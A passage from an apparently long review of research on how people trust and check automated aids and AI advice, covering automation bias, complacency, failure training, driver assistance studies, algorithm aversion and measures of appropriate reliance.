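The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The researchers then asked the student what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings compared with each other. The answers helped explain why 11 students had followed the false diagnosis.

Six of the 11 students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower, and one could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA but followed its diagnosis anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they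 had checked.

Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The students may instead have taken in the readings and then misremembered them. AFIRA's false diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three students could have filled a gap in their memory with what the diagnosis led them to expect.

The other experiment in Manzey and colleagues' article makes this less likely. Students who caught a false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right. Students who followed the false diagnosis spent no longer than usual and seem not to have noticed the contradiction at the time.

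An employer who logs how often staff open the source behind an AI's answer might find that the rate has not fallen in a year, and not know that some of them have stopped reading the sources they open. To find out, the employer would have to give them a wrong answer and see whether they catch it.

### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues expected trust and checking to depend on two feedback loops. One starts when the aid gives a correct answer. The user trusts the aid a little more and puts a little less effort into the next check. Because the aid is usually right, the reduced effort usually does no harm, and the user feels justified in reducing it further. Other researchers have called a similar process "learned carelessness".

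The other loop starts with a failure, which lowers trust and makes the user check more. The researchers expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one correct answer.

Trust ratings changed as the researchers predicted. But correct answers make people careless only if rising trust also leads them to check less, and it did not. Errors did not become more common either. Five of the 44 students followed the false diagnosis after 20 correct ones, compared with six of 44 after five correct ones.

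Over two hours of correct diagnoses, students in Manzey and colleagues' other experiment opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. People may take longer than two hours to start skipping essential checks, especially when they have just been told to make them.

### An aid that fails once in a thousand uses

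The loops matter most for aids that rarely fail. If one failure lowers trust by about as much as 20 correct answers raise it, an aid that is wrong more than once in about 20 uses will keep its users wary. With an aid that is wrong once in a thousand uses, trust would recover over the first 20 or so correct answers after a failure, and the user would trust the aid as much as before for the remaining 980.

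If someone uses the aid ten times a day, their trust would return within two working days, and the next failure would come after 100 working days on average. A new user would have a 61% chance of seeing no failure in the first 500 uses (0.999^500 ≈ 0.606).

The prediction for checking is less clear. If checking declines once trust has recovered, the effect of a training failure could disappear long before the next real failure. If checking becomes a habit that no longer depends on trust, as the two-hour session might suggest, users would keep making hundreds of checks that find nothing. Twenty diagnoses are far too few to show whether anyone would continue checking for that long.

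Not every user should keep checking. With the earlier figures of 0.9 for the chance that a check catches an error and 2 for the cost of a check, checking an aid that errs once in a thousand uses is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 2,222. If a missed error costs 100, a check saves 0.09 on average and the user is right to stop, but if it costs 10,000, a check saves 9 on average and the user should keep checking even through months of correct answers.

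Both users see the same long run of correct answers and have the same reason to relax, because neither can learn from a disaster that has not happened yet. A fading correction is therefore a problem mainly where errors are rare and very harmful, and those are also the jobs where people get the fewest reminders from the work itself that the machine can fail.

### Drivers and the limits they never met

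Research on adaptive cruise control covers longer periods. The system holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, but its sensors cannot handle every situation. It controls the car instead of giving advice, so drivers check it by watching the road and being ready to take over.

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how long drivers remember what they are told about such limits. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment, in which 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the system, another an idealised description that left out its problems, and a third a description that included extra problems that never occurred.

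The drivers also worked on a visual task while driving. The researchers reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would do less of this task and pay more attention to the road. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after the system had failed once in that kind of situation.

Correctly informed drivers also trusted the system more with each drive, even though they experienced its failures. Trust fell steadily among those who had read the idealised description, and it did not recover. In Berlin, trust recovered after a failure, but AFIRA then worked properly for two hours. These drivers took the same route with the same flawed system each time.

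The correctly informed drivers became more trusting but stayed watchful at the right moments, so rising trust is not a reliable sign that a correction has worn off.

Drivers in the third group tended to forget the problems they had read about but never encountered, and they were already less watchful for them on the second drive. Forgetting was sensible in this case because those problems did not exist, but a driver cannot tell whether a warning about a problem that has not happened yet is true or false.

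Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found that drivers also tended to forget true warnings about limits they had not experienced. Fifteen people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) ten times in two months, always on the same route. Their trust followed a power law, growing quickly at first and then by less with each drive. It levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel.

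The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (2022), a larger study, seems to contradict this. It followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months their understanding of the system improved, mostly because they learned more about its limits.

These drivers used their own cars for everyday trips, which probably exposed them to more of the limits than one repeated route would. The researchers also tested the drivers' knowledge six times, and each test may have reminded them of limits they would otherwise have forgotten.

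Drivers with a poor understanding of the system, who most needed correcting, did not improve with experience alone as others did. Some got worse, and one subgroup was highly confident despite its poor understanding.

Deliberately exposing drivers to unusual situations may help them understand a driver assistance system sooner. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023), 16 people who had never used the system drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. Some met only routine difficulties, such as slow traffic ahead, while others also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. The routine group needed four sessions to reach the understanding that the other group had after one.

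The group that met rare situations performed better throughout, but its later drives apparently included more rare situations. The result therefore supports repeated exposure without showing that a single lesson lasts for weeks. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only 16 drivers.

Understanding a system's limits may matter more than trusting it when it fails. In a study of 26 participants, *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues found that users' understanding of the system influenced their reaction to a failure, but their trust in it did not. The AAA Foundation's six-month study found no link between knowledge and driving in a final simulator test, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. Neither study supports judging a driver's readiness by a trust rating,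 though both are too small to settle the matter.

### Reminders and refresher failures

Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodically reminding users of limits they have not encountered, and the thesis suggests using the car's display for this. The two-month study did not test reminders, though, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

A refresher failure is a new error staged from time to time during routine work. The experiments on failure experience give some reason to expect it to work better than a written reminder. It would matter most for people who have not met a real failure recently, since the untrained Berlin students who experienced one missed alarm in the working session were almost level with the trained ones by the second one.

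*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians train on simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and that they make their own assessment before they see the AI's. It does not test how long the benefit would last or how often clinicians would need to repeat the training.

The trials of AI lessons also tested pupils soon after teaching, the Estonian pupils straight after the lesson and the French pupils two days after the workshop. Neither result shows whether pupils would still question a chatbot a month later, when they had forgotten the examples and received many good answers.

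The ability to check an aid's work may fade as well. In a month-long study, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, first with an AI's help and then alone. Their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. If using an aid weakens the skill needed to catch its errors, a reminder that it can fail will not be enough, and refreshers should include practice without the aid.

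A hospital could test refresher failures by training all its staff identically and then planting one wrong recommendation a month for half of them. Someone would have to intercept each planted error before it reached a patient and tell the staff member whether they had caught it. After six months, the hospital would give both groups the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, and count how many of each they accepted and how often they checked.

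For staff who use an aid ten times a day, one planted error a month is about one in 200 uses. If the aid itself errs once in a thousand uses, staff would see six times as many errors as it really makes, so the hospital should tell them the true rate.

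## Whether belief or attention decides if people check

Staged failures, explanations, warnings and refresher errors are based on the premise that people fail to check an aid because they believe it is right. If that is true, changing the belief will change how much they check. But people also skip checks because they are busy with something else, and learning that machines make mistakes does not make them less busy.

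A nurse looking after six patients may know that a heart monitor sometimes misses an irregular beat and still go an hour without looking at the trace. Another nurse, with only one patient, may think the monitor almost never fails but glance at the trace every few minutes because she has little else to do. The first nurse has the more realistic belief but checks less, and a lecture on faulty monitors would do little to make her check more often.

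### What would confirm the premise

To confirm the premise, an experiment would have to show that an intervention changed people's beliefs about the aid, that this change made them check more, and that the extra checking prevented errors. A drop in errors alone is not enough, because an intervention can work in other ways. Staged failures, for instance, also give people practice in finding faults, which could reduce errors even if beliefs stayed the same.

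There is reasonable evidence of a link between checking and errors, since the Berlin students who caught a false diagnosis had generally opened more of the readings they needed. The link between belief and checking is weaker. In Berlin, trust recovered after a failure while the extra checking persisted. Slides from the National Academies describe the correlation between trust in automation and dependence (how far people actually rely on it) as positive but often low. The slides cite a 2021 study by Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues and advise against using trust as a proxy for dependence.

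A low correlation does not refute the premise, though. An accountant might believe her software is right 99% of the time and still check every tax return because a mistake could cost a client thousands. A colleague with the same belief might check nothing because he only uses the software for internal memos. Even if both followed the rule for when a check is worth making, their beliefs would predict little about how much they checked. A fair test would keep the stakes and the effort constant, and ask people how often they expect the aid to err instead of how much they trust it.

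### The case for attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey make the main case for the rival, attention-based account in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conclude that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and persists despite training and instructions.

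Limited attention explains these findings better than a naive belief that machines do not err. If that belief were the cause, experience should have corrected it in experts, who have had years to learn that their equipment fails. Extra work should also make no difference, because it doesn't make the aid any more reliable. But if attention is limited, an expert with four tasks will attend to the three that need manual work and leave the one the machine is handling, without having to decide that the machine must be right.

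Attention can also fail when people can sense the contrary evidence directly. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it inadvertently, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something contradicted it. They did not need to look up a reading, so the effort of checking cannot explain the error. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

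The belief account can explain some of this. Experts mostly see equipment work, so they could reasonably come to rate its reliability highly. Practice without failures would lead beginners to rate it highly too. So if "simple practice" means more hours with an aid that is nearly always right, the belief account also predicts that it will not help.

The pilots' behavior is harder to explain this way. Noticing the motion and deciding that the aid was right would be a matter of belief, but the word "inadvertently" suggests that they made no such decision.

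Parasuraman and Manzey do not claim that attention alone explains complacency and automation bias. In their model, both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, and a person's beliefs about machines could be part of that interaction.

### Automation that stays the same and automation that changes

Much of the dispute stems from a flight simulation experiment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

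After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

The single-task result shows that people can watch an imperfect machine well if nothing else needs their attention. It also counts against the simplest version of the belief account, because someone certain that the routine never failed would have had no reason to watch it. However, people with nothing else to do may watch it anyway.

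A less extreme belief account can explain the effect of the other tasks, however, because users lose something when they look away from the steering. The earlier figures were 0.9 for the chance that a check catches an error and 100 for the loss from missing it. With those figures, if the loss from a glance is only 0.1, checking is worthwhile unless the user thinks the routine is at least 99.9% reliable. If the loss is 9, checking is worthwhile only for users who think reliability is below 90%. A user who believes 80% and one who believes 95% would then both check when monitoring is the only task, but only the first would keep checking when other tasks are added. This matches the main pattern in the experiment, where what people had seen of the machine's reliability mattered only when they were busy.

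The effect of constant reliability is a more serious problem for the belief explanation. If people judged the routine by its average reliability, those with the changing version should have watched less closely than those whose routine was always poor, and more closely than those whose routine was always good. Parasuraman and colleagues instead conclude that constant reliability itself induced complacency. People whose routine was always poor had plenty of evidence that it failed, and presumably saw more failures than people with the changing one. If they also stopped watching, they did so without believing the machine was perfect.

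Changing reliability repeatedly exposes people to failure, since a bad spell follows every good one. This may keep them alert because they notice change, whereas they tend to stop noticing failures that come at a steady rate. It may also change what they believe, because someone who has seen the routine get worse once knows that its recent record is a poor guide to the next ten minutes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but both suggest that a trainer might do better to stage failures in unpredictable clusters than to spread the same number evenly.

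### How failure training fits in

Manzey co-wrote both the review and the Berlin reports that failure experience increases checking. The two are compatible if the review's claim is only that training cannot eliminate automation bias. The conclusion in the review's abstract does not distinguish lectures from staged failures.

In 2012 Manzey and colleagues explained the Berlin results in terms of attention. They distinguished two ways of following wrong advice. A person may see information that contradicts the aid and decide to believe the aid anyway, which they called a decision bias in the strict sense. Or a person may accept the advice without looking for other information, which they compared to the complacency of an operator who stops monitoring. Most errors in the early Berlin experiments were of the second kind, and Manzey and colleagues attributed them to people withdrawing their attention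 from the aid or giving it to something else.

This leaves open why people withdrew their attention. Someone who thinks an aid is right has a good reason to look elsewhere, and someone who has just seen it fail has a reason to look back, so beliefs may affect checking by directing attention. On this reading, failure training changes a belief, which then changes attention. The accounts disagree only about lapses that occur when the belief is already accurate.

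Such lapses do happen, as with the Berlin students who opened every reading they needed but did not take in what they saw. More scepticism might have made them read more carefully, but their clicks show that they were not simply trusting AFIRA without checking.

The Berlin experiments also show that experiencing failures in training can help people even when they are busy. The students had two extra tasks, and Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency under such conditions, yet those who had experienced failures still checked more. No Berlin experiment on failure training removed the extra tasks, so we don't know whether the difference between the groups would disappear without them, as the effect of changing reliability did in 1993.

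The kind of check may matter too. In the Berlin study, an alarm signalled when students should check a diagnosis, but in the flight simulation nothing signalled that the routine had missed a malfunction. Inattention may therefore cause more omission errors than commission errors, which would fit the difference Skitka and colleagues found between the two kinds of error after training.

### An aid that is wrong and an aid that is gone

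Wickens and colleagues designed their process-control experiment to compare two equally unexpected failures. Earlier studies of decision aids had not kept people's expectations of the two errors equal. Participants worked through several trials with an aid that performed perfectly. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

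The aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload while it worked, but its failure made all three worse. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Both groups had seen the same flawless record, so there is no reason to think one believed in the aid more than the other. The difference in harm must have come from what the aid did when it failed. People notice when advice is missing and start work themselves, but wrong advice looks the same as the earlier correct advice, so nothing prompts them to check it.

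Although that result seems to favour attention, people who believed in the aid would behave the same way, because they cannot follow advice it hasn't given, however much they trust it. The experiment shows that equal beliefs can lead to very unequal harm, but not whether a weaker belief would have protected the people who received wrong advice. To test that, Wickens and colleagues would have needed another group whose aid had already failed once before it gave the wrong advice.

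The slower responses of people who lost the advice are a little easier to interpret, because they had no answer from the aid that they could wrongly trust. They may have stopped following the state of the plant while the aid made the diagnoses. Some of the slowdown may also come simply from losing useful help.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when their advice is less certain. This would make wrong advice easier to notice, closer to how noticeable missing advice is, at least when the aid can detect the uncertainty.

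### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

A recent trial with physicians combined a signal of this kind with a statement about how often the AI is right. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose to consult. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and, for each case, a numeric rating and a coloured light.

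Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing the physician's group. The group with the additional information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies would rate their confidence in each recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

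The accuracy figure seems meant to change a belief, and the light to direct attention. Because the same physicians received both, the trial cannot show which helped. The physicians may have become more sceptical of ChatGPT in general, or they may have paid little attention to the figure and slowed down when they saw a red light.

The accuracy figure might have done harm by itself. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so any benchmark figure well above 50% would have made ChatGPT look more accurate than it was in these cases. A physician who had expected 80% accuracy and then read a figure of 90% would have had reason to check less. If so, the light offset that harm as well as producing the whole improvement.

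Besides drawing attention, a red light changes the physician's belief about the case, because it indicates that this particular recommendation is less likely to be right. The physician might respond by checking the recommendation against the patient's symptoms, or might just reject every recommendation that comes with a red light. A physician who does the latter has begun to follow the light as a second aid, and will accept the first aid's errors whenever the light is green.

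The main outcome in the registry was the reasoning score, and a secondary one was whether the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct. Neither measures how often physicians expected ChatGPT to err or whether they looked anything up. The trial therefore shows that the package improved the result, but not whether it did so by changing what physicians believed, by making them check more, or both.

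A more informative trial would have four groups, which would receive the recommendations alone, with the accuracy figure, with the lights, or with both. The lights would need a fixed threshold, because in the actual trial their colours depended on the accuracy figure. The actual result of 7.6 points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the figure and the lights each contributed half of it, the researchers would need about four times as many physicians, or nearly 300, to detect each contribution as clearly as they detected the total.

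### An experiment to separate the accounts

The belief account better explains why students who had experienced missed alarms watched more closely during quiet periods than students who had only been warned, although both groups had the same tasks. It also explains why people could rely on an aid more after being told why it errs. The attention account better explains why people monitor well when they have nothing else to do, and why some open the right reading but fail to take it in. Both can explain why people follow wrong advice after a long run of right answers, so another experiment that only counts such errors would not help to choose between them.

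A better experiment would change belief and attention separately. Suppose operators use a fault-finder like AFIRA while doing two other tasks. One group learns its true error rate beforehand. A second group sees a bright border around the readings they need for each fault. The border appears whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, and the operators know this, so it directs their attention without giving them information about the aid's reliability. A third group gets both, and a fourth gets neither.

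Before starting, each operator predicts how many of the next 100 diagnoses will be wrong. The software records which readings they open. After a final false diagnosis, the experimenters ask the operators what the readings showed.

If belief decides whether people check, the operators who learned the error rate should open more readings, and those whose estimates of it rose most should show the largest increase. The border should make little difference to anyone who still thinks the aid is nearly perfect. If attention decides it, the border should increase checking and reduce errors without changing operators' estimates, while learning the error rate should change little except what operators say about the aid. If both matter, operators who get both the error rate and the border should do best.

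The experiment would have to be larger than the Berlin ones. It would need about 75 people in each group, or 300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 20% to 5%, which is roughly the difference Reichenbach and colleagues found after one early failure.

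## When correction goes too far and good advice is rejected

People who learn that an aid can fail may start to check it, but they may also reject advice that would have improved their results. This overcorrection is a form of disuse caused by an attempt to teach people about the aid's errors.

A pharmacist overcorrects if she ignores her software's correct warning about a drug interaction because the software was wrong last week. Looking up every prescription the software has approved is not overcorrection, because she will still dispense the same medicines as before, only more slowly. The extra work may be right or a waste of time, depending on how often the software errs and how much harm an error does.

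### A hundred cases

Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a user working alone has a 70% chance of being right in each case, including the ten the aid gets wrong. Overriding the aid here means going by one's own answer, which may match the aid's.

A user who accepts all of the aid's advice gets 90 of 100 cases right. Suppose a course makes the user suspicious without teaching anything about when the aid errs, and the user overrides it in 30 cases picked at random. The user gets 21 of those right and the aid gets 63 of the other 70 right, for a total of 84.

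Another user learns to recognise doubtful cases and overrides six of the aid's ten wrong answers and four of its 90 right ones. The aid is right in 86 of the 90 cases where this user accepts its answer, and the user is right in seven of the ten overridden cases, so 93 of the 100 final answers are correct.

| What the user does | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
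| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 30 cases at random | 7 | 27 | 84 |
| Overrides 6 wrong and 4 right answers | 4 | 4 | 93 |
| Ignores the aid | 0 | 90 | 70 |

Overriding a wrong answer adds 0.7 correct answers on average, and overriding a right one loses 0.3. Overriding therefore increases accuracy only if more than 30% of the overridden answers are wrong. For the selective user, 60% of them are wrong. For a user who overrides at random, only 10% are, because the aid errs 10% of the time.

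A general loss of trust moves the user from the first row of the table towards the last, and each random override lowers the number of correct cases by 0.2 on average. Only better discrimination can raise that number above 90. Loss of trust and better discrimination are easy to confuse because both reduce how much wrong advice people follow. A researcher who counted only that would report that the suspicious user makes 30% fewer commission errors, and would miss the six additional cases this user gets wrong.

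The assumption of equal accuracy matters because the cases an aid gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the user is right in only two of the ten cases that the aid gets wrong, and in 68 of the other cases, the selective user's total drops to 90.2, hardly better than accepting everything. If the aid instead fails on ten cases that the user always gets right, the total rises to about 94.7.

### From perfect to useless

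A user in this example who thought the aid was infallible and then saw it fail should conclude that it is right about 90% of the time. That is still much better than 70%, so the user should keep accepting its advice unless there is a reason to doubt it in a particular case.

All-or-none thinkers disregard a figure like 90% because they think a machine either works or doesn't. Once the aid makes an error, they decide it doesn't work and rely on their own judgement. Correcting their false belief that the aid never errs therefore lowers the number of cases they get right from 90 to 70. This reaction would explain why people who scored high on all-or-none thinking in the 2015 questionnaire studies lost more trust after an error.

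*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier findings that people often believe algorithms perform almost perfectly but quickly lose trust in them after even a small error.

People can also reject an aid without thinking that it is broken. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. The researchers say this assumption is often wrong and suggest telling people that the algorithm can learn. That message would be misleading if the aid does not change until somebody updates it. Such an aid may keep repeating the same error, but it is still worth using if it errs less often than its user.

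The timing of a failure may also matter. In Julian Sanchez's *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), people drove a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. They trusted the system less and thought it less reliable when its errors were more recent. Trainees who see the most dramatic failure at the end of the day may therefore return to work when they are most inclined to reject good advice.

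### Errors that look stupid

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported two experiments on a particularly damaging kind of error. People searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

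In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms made little difference.

Ignoring an aid because of its mistakes can lead to more errors than accepting all its answers. Suppose an airport scanner misjudges 10 of 50 easy bags but none of 50 difficult ones, while a screener working alone is right on 95% of the easy bags and 60% of the difficult ones. The best policy is to judge the easy bags by eye and trust the scanner on the difficult ones, which gives an average of 97.5 right answers out of 100. Accepting every answer from the scanner gives 90. A screener who ignores the scanner altogether because of its mistakes on easy bags averages 77.5.

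A scanner that misses a knife at the top of a bag may still detect one wrapped in a coat, because what is hard for people is not necessarily hard for machines. The screener's reasoning would be sensible if the scanner were a person, since a colleague who overlooked the first knife would probably overlook the second.

This is a problem for training with staged failures. Trainees have to notice the failures, and they most readily notice mistakes they would never have made themselves. A trainer who stages such mistakes may discourage trainees from using the aid in difficult cases, where they need it most. Madhavan and colleagues suggest giving operators specific information about the aid's limitations, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own.

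An experiment with generative AI did not find the same effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, participants did best by bidding what they thought a chance was worth.

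More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid about the same whether the tool had got easy diagrams wrong (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of five cents would be meaningful, and the experiment was large enough to show that a difference of that size was unlikely.

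A tool that fails half the time is worth less, so lower bids after more errors are not necessarily overcorrection. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Participants bid far less than this after a single error, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write a good prompt. But four more errors lowered their bids by only 6 cents, rather than 20, so they did not overreact to the additional errors.

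The two sets of results are hard to compare directly. In the target searches, people could disagree with the aid about a particular case, but the bidders had to decide whether to use the tool before they saw its output. People in 2026 may also have been used to AI that does hard things well and simple things badly. Anthis and colleagues found some support for this in an exploratory analysis. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference.

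So errors on easy cases may still put off newcomers, who are also the people most likely to attend an introductory course.

### Betting against a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that provide the best-known evidence that people reject a machine after seeing it err. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, others made 15 predictions themselves and learned how they had done, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

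Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus in ten further rounds. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Even so, people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

The same effect appeared when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, where human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it.

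This result is especially relevant to training because seeing the model err made people's beliefs about it more accurate but their choices worse. In the largest airline study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected about 15. It ranked 6 exactly right.

People who had seen both still expected the model to do better than they would, with about 16 states exactly right to their 9. Among all those who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 63% of people who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of people who had. A trainer who checks only whether trainees have learned how often an aid errs could miss this problem. Trainees also need to know how often they err themselves, and even that may not persuade them to use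 the better source.

Dietvorst and colleagues also report that people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human. Similarly, the students in the soldier-spotting study staked their cafeteria coupons on their own answers even though they knew the program was better.

The results have limits. The same team ran the larger airline study to repeat a smaller one, because it had seen weaker results in similar earlier studies. Many people still chose the model after seeing it err, and others rejected it without seeing any errors. The model also missed the exact answer most of the time, unlike an aid that gives nine correct diagnoses and then a false one. People had to choose one forecaster without knowing which cases it would get wrong, so the studies could show a general shift in trust but not whether anyone could tell good forecasts from bad ones.

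*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People can usually adjust the advice they get from a chatbot or a diagnostic aid, so experiments that offer an all-or-nothing choice may exaggerate how much advice people would reject at work.

People do not always prefer humans to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, but the experiment did not test how people react after watching an algorithm make mistakes.

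### Two scores instead of one

To tell a general shift from better discrimination, researchers have to record what people do with right advice and with wrong advice. The usual method is to have people answer alone, show them the advice and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that reveal something about reliance:

| First answer and advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
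|---|---|---|
| Answer right, advice wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Answer wrong, advice right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the advice agrees with a person's first answer, the final answer doesn't measure reliance, because the person would probably have given it anyway. The top row shows whether people resist wrong advice, and the bottom row shows whether they benefit from right advice. Overcorrection appears as a rise in the lower left cell.

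These scores can make the same behaviour look very different. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports results for non-experts in an art task and professionals in a dermatology task. When the advice was wrong and their own answer right, the art participants kept their answer 67% of the time on average and the dermatology participants 85%. When the advice was right and their own answer wrong, the art participants switched to it 31% of the time and the dermatology participants only 10%. The dermatology participants did better on the first measure partly because they ignored most advice, including advice that was right.

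In the art task, people who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right. One would expect this if people differed mainly in how much they trusted the AI. If they differed mainly in how well they could judge its answers, the same people should have done well in both situations. The relationship was weaker in dermatology.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found a similar trade-off among doctors who diagnosed a series of patients with help from a simulated AI. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% when it was not low. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was not high. Lowering everyone's trust would probably lead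 doctors to accept fewer wrong diagnoses but reject more correct ones.

The researchers therefore gave users arguments for the AI's advice when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. Among doctors and lay people answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A course that gives everyone the same warning does not adjust for these differences in trust. But users had to report their trust after every case, because the researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour alone.

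Other interventions have changed how much people rely on an AI without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time.

Some participants could see whether the assessments from the photographs and from the specifications agreed. Agreement made them follow the AI more, although the researchers had made it equally accurate in both cases. Disagreement did not make them more cautious. This is the opposite of overcorrection, because participants relied on the AI more overall but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. In a study that measured only responses to right advice, this would have looked like a success.

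Separate scoring is still uncommon. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies since 2018, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by people's behavior. It found no agreement on which measures to use. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is little evidence about the professionals whom employers are most likely to train.

Professionals may already reject more good advice than beginners. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and lay people made teaching decisions with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were right, tutors were wrong more often than lay people in three of the four conditions with AI help. The exception was the condition in which the AI explained its reasoning in text, which also reduced this kind of error overall. Such tutors may already distrust AI rather than believe it never errs, so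 a course full of AI failures might strengthen that distrust.

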